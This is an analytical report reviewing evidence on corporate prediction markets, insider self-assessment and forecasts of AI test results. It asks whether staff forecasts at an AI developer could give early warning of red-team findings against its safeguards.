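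Ford invited employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to bet on weekly sales of six models and on whether focus groups would like possible new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Participants could win one of a few $100 gift certificates in a lottery. Koch picked 58 employees, and 57 took part although they could win only recognition. They bet on events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, so Koch's results are weak evidence of how people judge their own projects.

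| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Benchmark | Ranges set with the product manager's help | Official sales forecast | Ranges and thresholds set by in-house experts |
| Reduction in mean squared error | 27% | 25% | 8–9% |
| p-value | 0.00004 | 0.104 | 0.002 |

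Mean squared error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It works like the Brier score but also applies to quantities such as the number of trucks sold.

### Did staff beat the official forecast?

Ford's market probably did beat the official forecaster, but the evidence is weaker than the 25% figure suggests. The p-value of 0.104 means that if the two had been equally good, a difference at least this large would still have turned up by chance about one time in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. The published version gives the same p-value, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Ford's comparison used only 78 forecasts, covering six vehicle models over 13 weeks.

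The official forecast was still useful. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best matched actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the official forecaster 0.38. If the same held at an AI developer, managers whose official forecast differed from the staff's would do better to move part of the way towards the staff's number than to adopt it.

Google's result is much stronger statistically but has a weaker benchmark. For a question about the number of Gmail users, for example, the organisers asked the Gmail product manager to help divide the possible numbers into five equally likely ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz then treated the centre of the middle range as an expert forecast. A manager helping a colleague write a question may not try as hard as someone whose job is to forecast truck sales.

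This comparison also covered only demand for Google's products. Nobody at Google had recorded a separate forecast of whether projects would finish on time, so the study can't show that staff beat their managers on deadlines. The staff's forecasts were also least accurate on deadlines.

### Optimism about the company's own work

In the earlier paper, Cowgill and colleagues found that Google's traders were too optimistic, overpricing contracts on outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. The overpricing was largest on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a product would be ready by a certain date. Traders paid an average of 46 cents on the dollar for the answer that was better for Google, but those contracts paid out only about 20% of the time.

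The 2013 draft broke the bias down by topic:

- On whether projects would finish on time, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 24 percentage points.
- On demand for products, the overpricing was about 4 points, which could easily be chance.
- On news from outside the company, traders were too pessimistic, by about 11 points.

People were therefore most hopeful about things they and their colleagues controlled. A forecast of whether a red team will get past the company's safeguards is also a judgement on colleagues' work. Suppose the true chance is 45% and staff understate it by 24 points, as Google's traders did with missed deadlines, so that they forecast 21%. If the official estimate is 10%, the forecast gap would be 11 points instead of 35, and an alarm set at 30 points would not go off. Nobody has tested whether the bias carries over to safety questions, but a developer should assume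 that there may be a large problem even when the gap is small.

A biased forecast can still be more accurate than the official one. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. Traders priced good outcomes at 46%, which was too high but closer to the actual rate than 65%. The comparison is rough because the 65% was general advice, not an estimate for these particular goals.

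The draft also reported optimism at Ford, though the published abstract mentions it only at Google. At Ford, anyone who wanted to bet on a good outcome had to buy, so the researchers couldn't separate optimism from a general preference for buying. Ford's staff badly misjudged the focus groups. Traders gave features with mixed support among employees a fair chance, but none of these features reached the required level of interest. Because focus groups are outside judges, this market was the closest in the study to a forecast of an external evaluation, and it was also the worst calibrated. It covered 48 features over about two weeks before Ford changed the rules, so nobody knows whether the traders would have improved with experience.

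In 2005, traders at Google overpriced good outcomes by about 21 points, but by September 2007 the bias had disappeared. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say this happened because experienced traders made money by betting against optimistic ones, and because people who traded badly tended to drop out. New employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were more optimistic than longer-serving staff.

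An AI developer could not count on such quick learning. Google asked 25 to 30 questions every quarter, about as many as Anthropic's staff could have answered in all of 2026 under the assumptions in the previous section. In a survey, poor forecasters also keep as much influence as good ones unless the organiser scores everyone's forecasts and weights later answers by those scores.

When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points, and the effect faded within about two days. Staff may therefore be too optimistic if they answer on the day of a successful launch. Optimism also grew from close to zero in the first ten trades on a question to about 16 points by the second hundred. Hopeful topics may have attracted more trading, or traders may have been influenced by seeing the price and one another's enthusiasm. If the second explanation is right,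 private answers collected once would be less biased.

### Project members and everyone else

The Google data included each trader's job and projects, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could see how employees bet on their own projects.

Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Their trades leaned optimistic, but they did not systematically make or lose money. The lean is statistically clear only for the friends, because the estimate for the members is about as large but much less certain.

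The employees who bet well were somewhat further removed from the projects. Engineers earned about 9 cents more per one-dollar contract than other employees. Staff at headquarters and those with longer service were less optimistic. From this, Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe a broader group of insiders, the long-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew enough to judge a project and had less reason to overrate it. Their bets pushed prices back towards realistic levels.

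Project members may have had good information and still failed to profit from it. Wishful thinking may have distorted their bets, or the information may have spread to colleagues and been reflected in the price before members traded on it. They may also have bet on success because managers were watching. Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so it would have been awkward for a team to bet against its own launch. The researchers couldn't tell overconfidence from this kind of tactical betting, though they thought both played a part.

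A team member who knew that a project was in trouble could also stay out of the market, whereas with a survey, the company can at least see which teams didn't answer. Of the 6,425 employees with an account, only 1,463 ever traded, and those who did were more likely than others to be programmers and to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker.

The Google result gives developers a reason to poll well beyond the team whose work is being tested. The most useful forecasters of a red team's success may be engineers who know the safeguards but aren't responsible for them, for example because they review the code, worked on an earlier version or maintain a system that depends on it. If the organisers poll the whole company and report one median, this group's forecasts will be lost among those of people who know little. The organisers should also ask the builders, but report their answers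 separately and allow for their usual optimism. If the people who built a safeguard give it a 70% chance of failing, they are forecasting against both their pride and their interests, so managers should take that more seriously than a reassuring 10% from the same people.

### Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and others

The result that looks most like an early warning comes from Siemens, where Ortner (1998) ran a market on whether a software project would be ready on time. The company's planning tools suggested that it could meet the deadline, but traders were sure it would not, and they were right. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, includes this case. However, it covers only one project, and software projects run late often enough that pessimistic traders will be right fairly often.

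At Hewlett-Packard, Chen and Plott (2002) had staff bet on printer sales. Chen told BusinessWeek (2006) that the market was more accurate than the company's own forecasts in six cases out of eight. If the two methods were equally good, the market would do at least this well about one time in seven, so this too is weak evidence on its own. The markets at both companies had only about 20 to 60 traders, which suggests that a developer would not need thousands of participants. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2013) ran a larger sales experiment at Intel, with 46 combinations of product and period. Cowgill and Zitzewitz consider it roughly comparable in scale to Ford's 78.

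Two other companies asked questions closer to the ones a safety team would ask. By 2006 Microsoft had run 15 to 20 markets, some of them on how many bugs people would report in a piece of software in a given period. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a large maker of video games that used to rely on its marketing staff to predict its games' scores on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. A start-up called Crowdcast persuaded the company to ask hundreds of the people who made and tested the games instead, giving each $10,000 in play money. The executives were delighted with the forecasts, but their reaction doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. The arrangement has the same structure as the proposal, with an official estimate, an insider forecast and an outside verdict.

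Results from forecasting sales and deadlines may not carry over to safety findings. Weekly truck sales follow a trend, and forecasters see the answer within a few weeks and can try again. Whether a project meets its deadline depends mostly on the people making the forecast. A red team's success depends on outsiders who are trying to surprise the company, and serious findings may be too rare for staff to get much practice at predicting them. The company studies suggest that employees often have information that official forecasts leave out, and that small rewards are enough to collect some of it, but they can't show that employees know which safeguards will fail.

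The successes are also a selected group. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015) points out that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only companies that agreed to share data, and that markets that work badly tend not to last long enough to be studied. Yagudin and colleagues add that academics have a reason to exaggerate how promising their subject is. They also cite a review of laboratory markets, which found that prices reflect public information much better than private information, the kind an early warning depends on.

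### What managers did with the forecasts

Google's market visibly affected at least one decision. For six quarters in a row, the company had set a goal of hiring a senior executive to lead some new work, and failed each time. Traders had given the goal very low odds. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive brought this up and joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Managers then changed the plans for the new team and the type of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

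Managers already knew how often they had failed, but the market showed everybody how little the staff believed in the goal. This seems to have made another failure harder to tolerate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to test whether such effects were common by choosing at random which goals got a market, but they calculated that Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect.

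The market also left out some of the most important subjects. It covered over 60% of the company's quarterly goals, but Google excluded some projects because too few people were allowed to know about them. Google also excluded goals closely tied to the share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the questions executives most wanted a probability for were so sensitive that anyone who looked at the price would become an insider under securities law.

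An AI developer has the same problem with unreleased models and unpatched weaknesses. A private survey reduces this problem because employees don't see the combined forecast, but the questions can still reveal what the company fears.

### Why most companies stopped

The markets at Google and Ford had closed by the time the study appeared in 2015, despite their accuracy. Yagudin and colleagues list more than two dozen well-known companies that have used prediction markets and conclude that most gave them up after a short trial. They say they are much more confident that this happened than they are in any explanation for it.

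The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for decades, blames office politics. He argues that markets expose hypocrisy and take away people's excuses. For instance, a manager who volunteers to chair a hiring committee may say he wants the best candidate for the company when he really wants an ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would make that hard to hide. Yagudin and colleagues, who report this account, compare such a market to a socially awkward colleague who is often right but unwelcome in meetings.

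Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to be closed or limited after it had pointed to problems with a project. One of the projects, which they could not name, became a failure that they believe most readers would have heard of. They also suggest less embarrassing motives. Managers may have already known about the problem and not wanted to discourage the rest of the staff, or they may have feared creating inside information that the company would have to disclose to shareholders.

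Yagudin and colleagues accept that politics matters but give more weight to practical problems. Somebody has to maintain the software, write the questions and settle disputes about the answers. Few questions are both precise enough to settle and useful to managers. Staff time is also expensive. Yagudin and colleagues roughly estimate that Google's first market cost $1.5 million in wages, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. The forecasts may also change few decisions. For example, a manager who learns that a project will probably be late may already be doing everything possible to speed it up.

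They also raise an objection that challenges the main premise of the staff-forecast proposal. If an employee knows the truth and cannot get managers to listen, something is wrong with the company, and a small prize is unlikely to draw the information out. They concede that an anonymous market might, because betting is less risky than speaking up, but convincing staff that their bets were anonymous would take extra work.

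If managers close markets to avoid embarrassment, closures should follow bad news, as they did in those four cases. If markets fail because of upkeep and lack of use, they should fade when their champions leave, as happened at Hewlett-Packard and Google. Hewlett-Packard's market apparently ended when the university collaboration behind it did. At Google, the employees who had founded the market left, and nobody quite knew what to do with it. Google's executives had tolerated embarrassing prices on the company's internal home page for years. So both explanations are probably right about some companies. Wolfram (2015), in *Have Corporate Prediction Markets Had Their Heyday?*, interviewed several dozen executives and found that managers often didn't trust the markets and were more interested in big data and social media.

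An AI developer can answer the practical objections more easily than Hanson's. An external evaluation provides a subject, a date and a judge, and a worried manager can have the safeguards tested again. But a forecast of a bad safety finding is most valuable when it contradicts what managers have said, and a company that can quietly drop the exercise after the first embarrassing result gains little warning from it.

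### Markets that are still running

In the first year or so of Gleangen, Google's second prediction market, more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions. Anyone could propose a question, and a team of moderators rewrote the bad ones. Participants could earn play money and a place on a leaderboard. The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives took much notice of it. Staff used it most to work out when they would have to return to the office after the pandemic.

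In a 2026 Asterisk article, the market's creator still calls it Google's "current internal prediction market". So at least one leading AI developer seems to have a system for collecting staff forecasts, though nothing public suggests that Google uses it for safety evaluations.

*The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), an earlier essay by the same person, describes how hard it was to turn Gleangen's predictions into something decision-makers could use. In an online discussion of the essay, the creator quoted its main lesson, which was that forecasting a company's own progress and acting on the forecast means dealing with managers' careers and loyalties, while forecasting what competitors will do has almost none of these problems. The creator thought this was also true of forecasting what regulators will do. Forecasting a safety finding falls somewhere in between, because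 an outsider decides the result but the company's own managers have to answer for it.

Gleangen's play money also keeps the stakes low. On public markets with real money, inside knowledge can be worth a lot. GRIP's *Second prediction market insider trading case targets Google employee* reports that American authorities accuse a Google software engineer of using confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. A developer that asks hundreds of employees about an unannounced evaluation should expect that some of them could bet on it elsewhere, and should tell them beforehand that they may not.

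## How well do insiders predict an outside verdict?

In most of the company markets, a sales figure or a date settled the bets. The result of an external evaluation often depends on somebody's judgement, so forecasters have to predict how the evaluators will judge the work as well as how good it is. The best evidence on this comes from universities, where outsiders regularly grade research and several teams have asked researchers to predict the grades.

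### Chemists and the Research Excellence Framework

Every few years, panels of experts grade the research of British university departments, and the grades help decide how much public money each university gets. The 2014 round, called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), covered six years of work. Estimates of its cost range from almost £60 million to about £250 million, which prompted some interest in cheaper ways to arrive at the same grades.

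Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, invited researchers and PhD students from all the country's chemistry departments to forecast how 33 of those departments would score in a research evaluation. Sixteen people took part. They first guessed each department's average score, from 0 to 4, in a survey. They then had two weeks to bet £30 worth of points on the same scores in a prediction market.

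| Predictor | Correlation with the actual score | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey, simple average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Score in the previous assessment (2008) | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With so few departments, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval around the market's 0.71 runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which includes all the other figures in that column.

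The market nevertheless had smaller errors than the survey. This is possible because correlation doesn't measure the size of errors. A forecaster who rates every department half a point too low would be wrong every time but still have a perfect correlation. The chemists' survey answers ranged from 1.7 to 3.8, a much wider spread than the real scores, while the market's forecasts stayed between 2.6 and 3.5.

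The narrower range came in large part from how the organisers set up the market. Traders bet on eight ranges of scores, which all started at the same price. The average of the midpoints is 2.75, so the market forecast 2.75 for every department until somebody traded on it. Nobody traded on Heriot-Watt or Queen's Belfast, so their forecasts stayed at 2.75, and they scored 3.01 and 2.93. More than half of the departments drew bets from four people or fewer. The starting forecast happened to be close to the weaker departments' scores, and thin trading left their forecasts near it. So part of the market's accuracy came from starting prices that were set without any information about chemistry. The organisers of a staff survey could get a similar benefit by moving extreme answers towards the historical average.

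In the last row of the table, a six-year-old score that anyone could look up predicted the result about as well as the chemists did. An AI developer has a similar number. If the last red team got past four out of ten safeguards, the developer can forecast a 40% chance of failure for each safeguard in the next test. Employees' forecasts are worth collecting only if they are more accurate than that.

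Employees' forecasts would be most useful where the past is a bad guide, and the chemists did not forecast well there. The big surprise of the round was Liverpool, which scored 3.50, second only to Cambridge, when the market had predicted 2.85, in the middle of the field. However, most of these forecasters were not insiders in the relevant sense, because a chemist at Bristol, for example, is an informed outsider on 32 of the 33 departments.

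The study also found that departments that submitted a smaller share of their eligible staff tended to do better than the survey had predicted (a correlation of −0.68). The chemists had apparently forecast the quality of the departments, while the panels graded what the departments chose to submit. The same mistake is possible at any organisation that can choose what evaluators see. Employees at an AI developer could make it if they don't know which model version or documents the company is giving to the evaluators.

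### Staff who rated their own departments' papers

A later pilot by the University of Bristol and Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, used forecasters who were closer to true insiders, since academics bet on papers from their own department. *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality* (Thompson, Dreber and colleagues, 2022) describes six markets at three universities, covering 170 papers and other outputs. Participants predicted which would score above a certain threshold in the REF.

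The markets were right more than 70% of the time, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the benchmark. The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers cleared the threshold. If half did, it is a good result, but if 70% did, anyone could have matched it by always answering yes. The correlation is easier to judge, because squaring it shows that the market ratings accounted for about 23% of the variation in the benchmark ratings.

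Another limitation is that the researchers compared the markets with mock panels, which departments convene to rehearse for the REF, because universities never learn the real REF scores of individual papers. The academics were therefore predicting what a panel set up by their own department would think. The markets didn't systematically rate papers higher or lower than the panels did, but this comparison couldn't reveal any optimism that the panels shared. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tested the method by having staff forecast the results of its internal red team.

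The pilot took considerable staff time. According to Thomson's post about it, *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?*, the typical participant spent 1 hour 50 minutes on it. An average market had 13 participants and 28 papers, which works out at about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. Some of the university representatives who discussed the results thought that a small panel was more efficient. If two hundred employees each spent as long as the typical participant, forecasts for one evaluation would take about 370 hours. A five-question survey would take far less, because most employees would need only a few minutes.

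According to Jisc's *Prediction markets FAQs* (2020), the organisers offered prize money partly to discourage participants from betting on the papers they wanted to do well. In one market, models that used only publication data, such as citations, were about as accurate as the academics. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the academics had partly relied on the same data. Here too, much of what insiders contributed could have come from publication data.

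### Authors who forecast the fate of their own papers

The largest test of insiders against outside judges took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, which received over 9,000 papers that year. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked every author for the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers. They got 9,907 answers, covering about 70% of the papers. The authors belong to the same profession as an AI developer's technical staff, and they were predicting how strangers would judge work they knew in detail.

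Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance. Their median forecast was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of the papers. More than one forecast in twenty was 100%. They made these forecasts even though the question included the acceptance rate for the previous four years, about 21%.

Inside knowledge helped little, as measured by Brier scores, where lower is better. An author who had copied the 21% from the form into every box would have scored about 0.20, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The best-performing group, senior researchers whom the conference had invited to oversee its reviewers, averaged 0.33. Invited reviewers averaged 0.36, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Both groups did better than authors whom the conference had not invited to review. This suggests that experience as an evaluator makes people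 somewhat better at forecasting evaluators' decisions, though the conference may simply have invited more experienced researchers.

Authors' forecasts were close to the actual acceptance rate up to about 35%. Above that, papers with higher forecasts were not accepted more often, so a forecast of 90% was no more informative than one of 50%.

If this pattern carries over to safety, managers should trust low staff forecasts more than high ones. An employee who gives a safeguard a 20% chance of surviving the red team is probably close to the truth, while a forecast of 85% may show little more than that the employee isn't worried. Fewer than 15% of the answers at NeurIPS were below 40%, so an organiser should also expect the informative forecasts to be a small minority, which a median would hide. Google's staff were also too optimistic, overpricing good outcomes on their own projects.

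Some of the forecasting failure came from inconsistent reviewing. In the same year, NeurIPS sent 10% of the papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, so even someone who knew that one committee had accepted a paper should have given it only about a 50% chance with the other. But such noise is a reason to forecast close to the average acceptance rate, and about half of the authors' forecasts were 75% or higher.

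Rastogi and colleagues also considered whether the authors answered honestly. If authors thought there was even a small chance that reviewers or co-authors would see their answers, they had a reason to exaggerate. The organisers promised confidentiality, but the data can't show whether every author believed them.

### Rankings of one's own work

People who are poor at rating their own work numerically might still be able to tell which parts of it are better. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author's ranking agreed with the decision 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference.

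*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise at another big AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with rankings from 1,342 authors. On a 10-point scale, reviewers gave an average of 4.80 to the papers that authors ranked first and 4.50 to those they ranked last. The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is small. ICML accepted about 38% of the papers ranked first and 26% of those ranked last.

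Authors were also fairly realistic about these rankings. Su and colleagues asked them how likely their lowest-ranked paper was to score at least as well as their highest-ranked one. The average answer was 37%, and it happened to 42% of them. This error is far smaller than the one at NeurIPS, although the population was much the same. This is probably because authors were comparing two of their own papers, so their general optimism about their work cancelled out.

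The more interesting question for a developer is whether the insiders' view adds anything to what the outsiders have already found. Su and colleagues tested this with a method called the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible until they agree with the author's ranking. Formally, it replaces the reviewers' scores y with the adjusted scores r that minimise

(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

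on condition that no paper ends up with a lower score than one the author ranked below it. Suppose reviewers give four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third paper is better than the second. The method gives both of these papers the average of 7 and 4, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

To see whether this helped, the researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score and compared it with the other reviewers' scores. The adjusted scores matched better, so insiders knew something that a single outside reviewer had missed. In the follow-up in *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the mean squared error fell 15%, from 2.55 to 2.17, for authors with only two papers, and by more than half for the two authors with 17 papers each.

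Authors may even know things that the whole review panel misses. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) followed the papers for 16 months after the conference and found that the authors' rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Even among papers with similar scores, the authors' favourites got more citations. This could be partly because people tend to promote the work they like best.

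ICML put the idea into practice in 2026. When an author's ranking and the reviewers' scores are far apart, the conference flags the paper so that the person in charge of its reviews takes another look. This is the nearest thing to a forecast gap in regular use, and ICML uses it cautiously, only to prompt this second look. Unlike the staff proposal, ICML makes the comparison after the outsiders have reported. Su and colleagues expect to publish results from this trial, in which the rankings have consequences for the first time. In 2023, only 59% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted.

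A developer could borrow the method by asking employees to rank ten safeguards from most to least likely to fail, alongside or instead of asking for ten probabilities. Managers could rank them too, and a safeguard that engineers considered the most likely to fail and managers the least likely would deserve a closer look. But a ranking can't show that all ten are weak, so it wouldn't reveal overconfidence shared by the whole company.

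### Companies that assess themselves

Conference authors risk little by forecasting honestly, but companies risk much more when they report their own weaknesses. Accounting provides evidence of how companies' self-assessments change when an examiner can read them.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies must assess their own controls against accounting errors and fraud, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion. How often the two agree can be a misleading measure of how well insiders foresee the auditor's verdict. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, build on earlier research showing that companies and their auditors often both fail to report weaknesses that exist. If both say the controls are sound in such a case, the company has predicted the verdict correctly, but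 its managers have learned nothing about the weakness.

The tax evidence is more detailed. A company may claim a deduction that the tax authority could later reject, and since 2007 American companies have had to disclose the money they set aside for this possibility. Such a reserve is much like a forecast of an outside verdict. But public accounts showed only the total, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not tell which deductions a company was worried about. In 2010 the IRS began requiring companies to list and describe, on a form called Schedule UTP, the federal tax positions behind their reserves.

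Towery, in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, used confidential tax returns from 2007 to 2011 to test whether companies responded to the disclosure rule by no longer claiming doubtful deductions or by no longer admitting that the deductions were doubtful. The rule took effect in 2010 for companies with at least $100 million in assets but did not reach smaller ones until 2012, so the smaller companies served as a comparison group. The affected companies reported lower reserves, which made their forecasts look better, but they did not claim fewer tax benefits.

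Reserves fell more at companies under continual audit, which could be sure that someone would read the form. An IRS official quoted in Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP* was unimpressed by companies that filed no schedule, in effect claiming that nothing in their returns was uncertain.

A tax reserve is more like the official estimate in the staff proposal than the insider forecast, because the responsible managers set it and sign it. If an auditor or regulator can demand to see the official estimates, managers will probably record lower ones. If the staff's answers don't change, the gap between the two will then widen even though nobody is hiding a problem from management. A developer that wants a meaningful gap therefore needs to keep its official estimates from the evaluator before the verdict, and perhaps afterwards too.

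### Forecasts of AI test results

Forecasts about AI systems come closest in subject to the staff proposal, but almost none of the forecasters worked at the company that built the system. The studies mostly compare experts with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but no special knowledge of the field.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

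Both groups made this large error on a question that is obviously important for safety. OpenAI employees with early access to o3 could simply have run the test. This is the clearest case in this literature where insiders would have predicted better than outsiders, but only because they could see the answer sooner, and their managers could have seen it just as soon.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a second study from the institute, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite. It concerned a trial in which Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups, one allowed to use only the internet and the other also allowed to use several AI models available in mid-2025. The researchers had asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group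 would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77), median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Everyone expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference in this trial. The virologists, who had the most hands-on knowledge, were the furthest off. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. The groups were small, so the exact differences between them are unreliable, but their order held in more than three-quarters of the researchers' checks.

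The table also shows that the virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Their two medians are 10 points apart and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart, so the two groups expected a similar benefit from AI in percentage points. Perhaps people who do something every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. If so, an engineer who knows exactly where a safeguard is weak may overestimate how quickly a red team will find the spot. Safety engineers' forecasts could then be too high for a reason unrelated to pessimism.

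Forecasters underestimated the model in the first study, where it answered test questions, but overestimated the effect of models in the second, where people used them to do physical work. Test scores have generally risen faster than expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer (60% against 72.6%), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

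Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would arrive in six to 18 months.

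The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

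Todd's ranking is the best evidence that people inside AI companies foresee AI's progress better than outsiders do, but there are reasons for caution. Company leaders are not a representative sample of staff. They have a commercial interest in making bold predictions, which happened to be right in a period of unusually fast progress, and they can help make their predictions come true. Some outsiders also did about as well. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by people outside the big companies, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described.

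The superforecasters came first in the laboratory trial but near the bottom of Todd's comparison. A plausible explanation is that they rely on past rates of change, which helps when a new tool disappoints in practice but hurts when a trend speeds up. A comparison group of only superforecasters could therefore be too calm about a model that is much more capable than the last one, and the gap between their forecasts and the staff's would then be informative. On questions about what attackers can do in practice, the same group might be a useful check on staff who are too alarmed.

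### Employees against informed outsiders

No study in this literature has compared how well employees and informed outsiders predict what an external evaluator would find at the employees' own company. Related evidence is mixed. Company leaders predicted general AI progress better than most outsiders did. Conference authors' predictions were less accurate than a number printed on the form, although their rankings improved on the outside reviewers' scores. The virologists, who were insiders only in that they knew the craft, predicted less accurately than generalists.

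A fair assessment would apply two tests to staff forecasts. The first is whether they are more accurate than simple baselines, such as the rate at which earlier evaluations made similar findings. The second is whether they improve a forecast that already includes those baselines and the outsiders' view. The second test is easier to pass, and passing it is enough to justify asking staff. At Ford, for instance, a combination of the market and official forecasts fitted the sales figures better than either did alone. Authors' rankings at ICML would pass the second test, but authors' probabilities at NeurIPS failed the first.

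Suppose earlier red teams got past 40% of a company's safeguards. If that rate holds, someone who forecasts 40% every time can expect a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If staff average 0.30, their raw probabilities are less accurate than that constant forecast. But if the safeguards they rated most likely to fail did fail twice as often as the rest, the company can keep their ranking, adjust the probabilities to match the record, and score better than the constant forecast.

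Outside forecasts to compare with employees' own have become much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could answer the same questions about a red team within minutes, and a developer could run it internally without telling dozens of outsiders about an unannounced test. Alexander cautions that nobody yet knows how well this skill holds up on less conventional questions. Whether a particular team will break a particular safeguard is a fairly ordinary yes-or-no question, but there is little public history to learn from. That lack of history should also give employees their best chance of beating the AI forecasters.

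## When does a wrong forecast say nothing about safety?

A poor Brier score shows that a forecast was wrong but not why. Suppose most of a developer's safety engineers expect a red team to get past a safeguard, and the red team reports that the safeguard held. The engineers may have misjudged the safeguard, or the red team may never have tested the part the engineers were worried about. In the second case, the wrong forecast has nothing to do with the model. Accountants have studied a similar confusion for about fifty years, in which people who hear that a company has passed its audit often believe the auditors checked far more than they did.

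### The audit expectation gap

In 1974, Carl Liggio, then general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, wrote about an "expectation gap", meaning the difference between the performance accountants expect of an audit and what readers of the accounts expect. This was the earliest use of the term for audits, according to *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by ACCA, an international body of accountants.

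Brenda Porter's 1993 study compared different things: what society expects of auditors and what society believes they deliver. Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, reviewed 88 articles on the subject and gives Porter's main results. Porter asked people in New Zealand about 30 suggested duties of auditors. Some respondents worked in or near finance, such as auditors, company officers and analysts, while others were lawyers, journalists or ordinary members of the public. Porter divided the gap into three parts:

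- Unreasonable expectations made up 34%. These are demands that no auditor can reasonably meet, such as a guarantee that a company is financially sound.
- Deficient standards made up 50%. These are duties that people can reasonably expect of auditors but that no law or professional rule imposes.
- Deficient performance made up 16%. These are existing duties that people think auditors perform badly.

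The 16% measures opinion, because respondents rated auditors' work without inspecting any audits. Even so, they were mostly unhappy about things auditors had no duty to do. A 2017 survey in Libya produced almost the same split, with 36% for unreasonable expectations, 49% for standards and 15% for performance.

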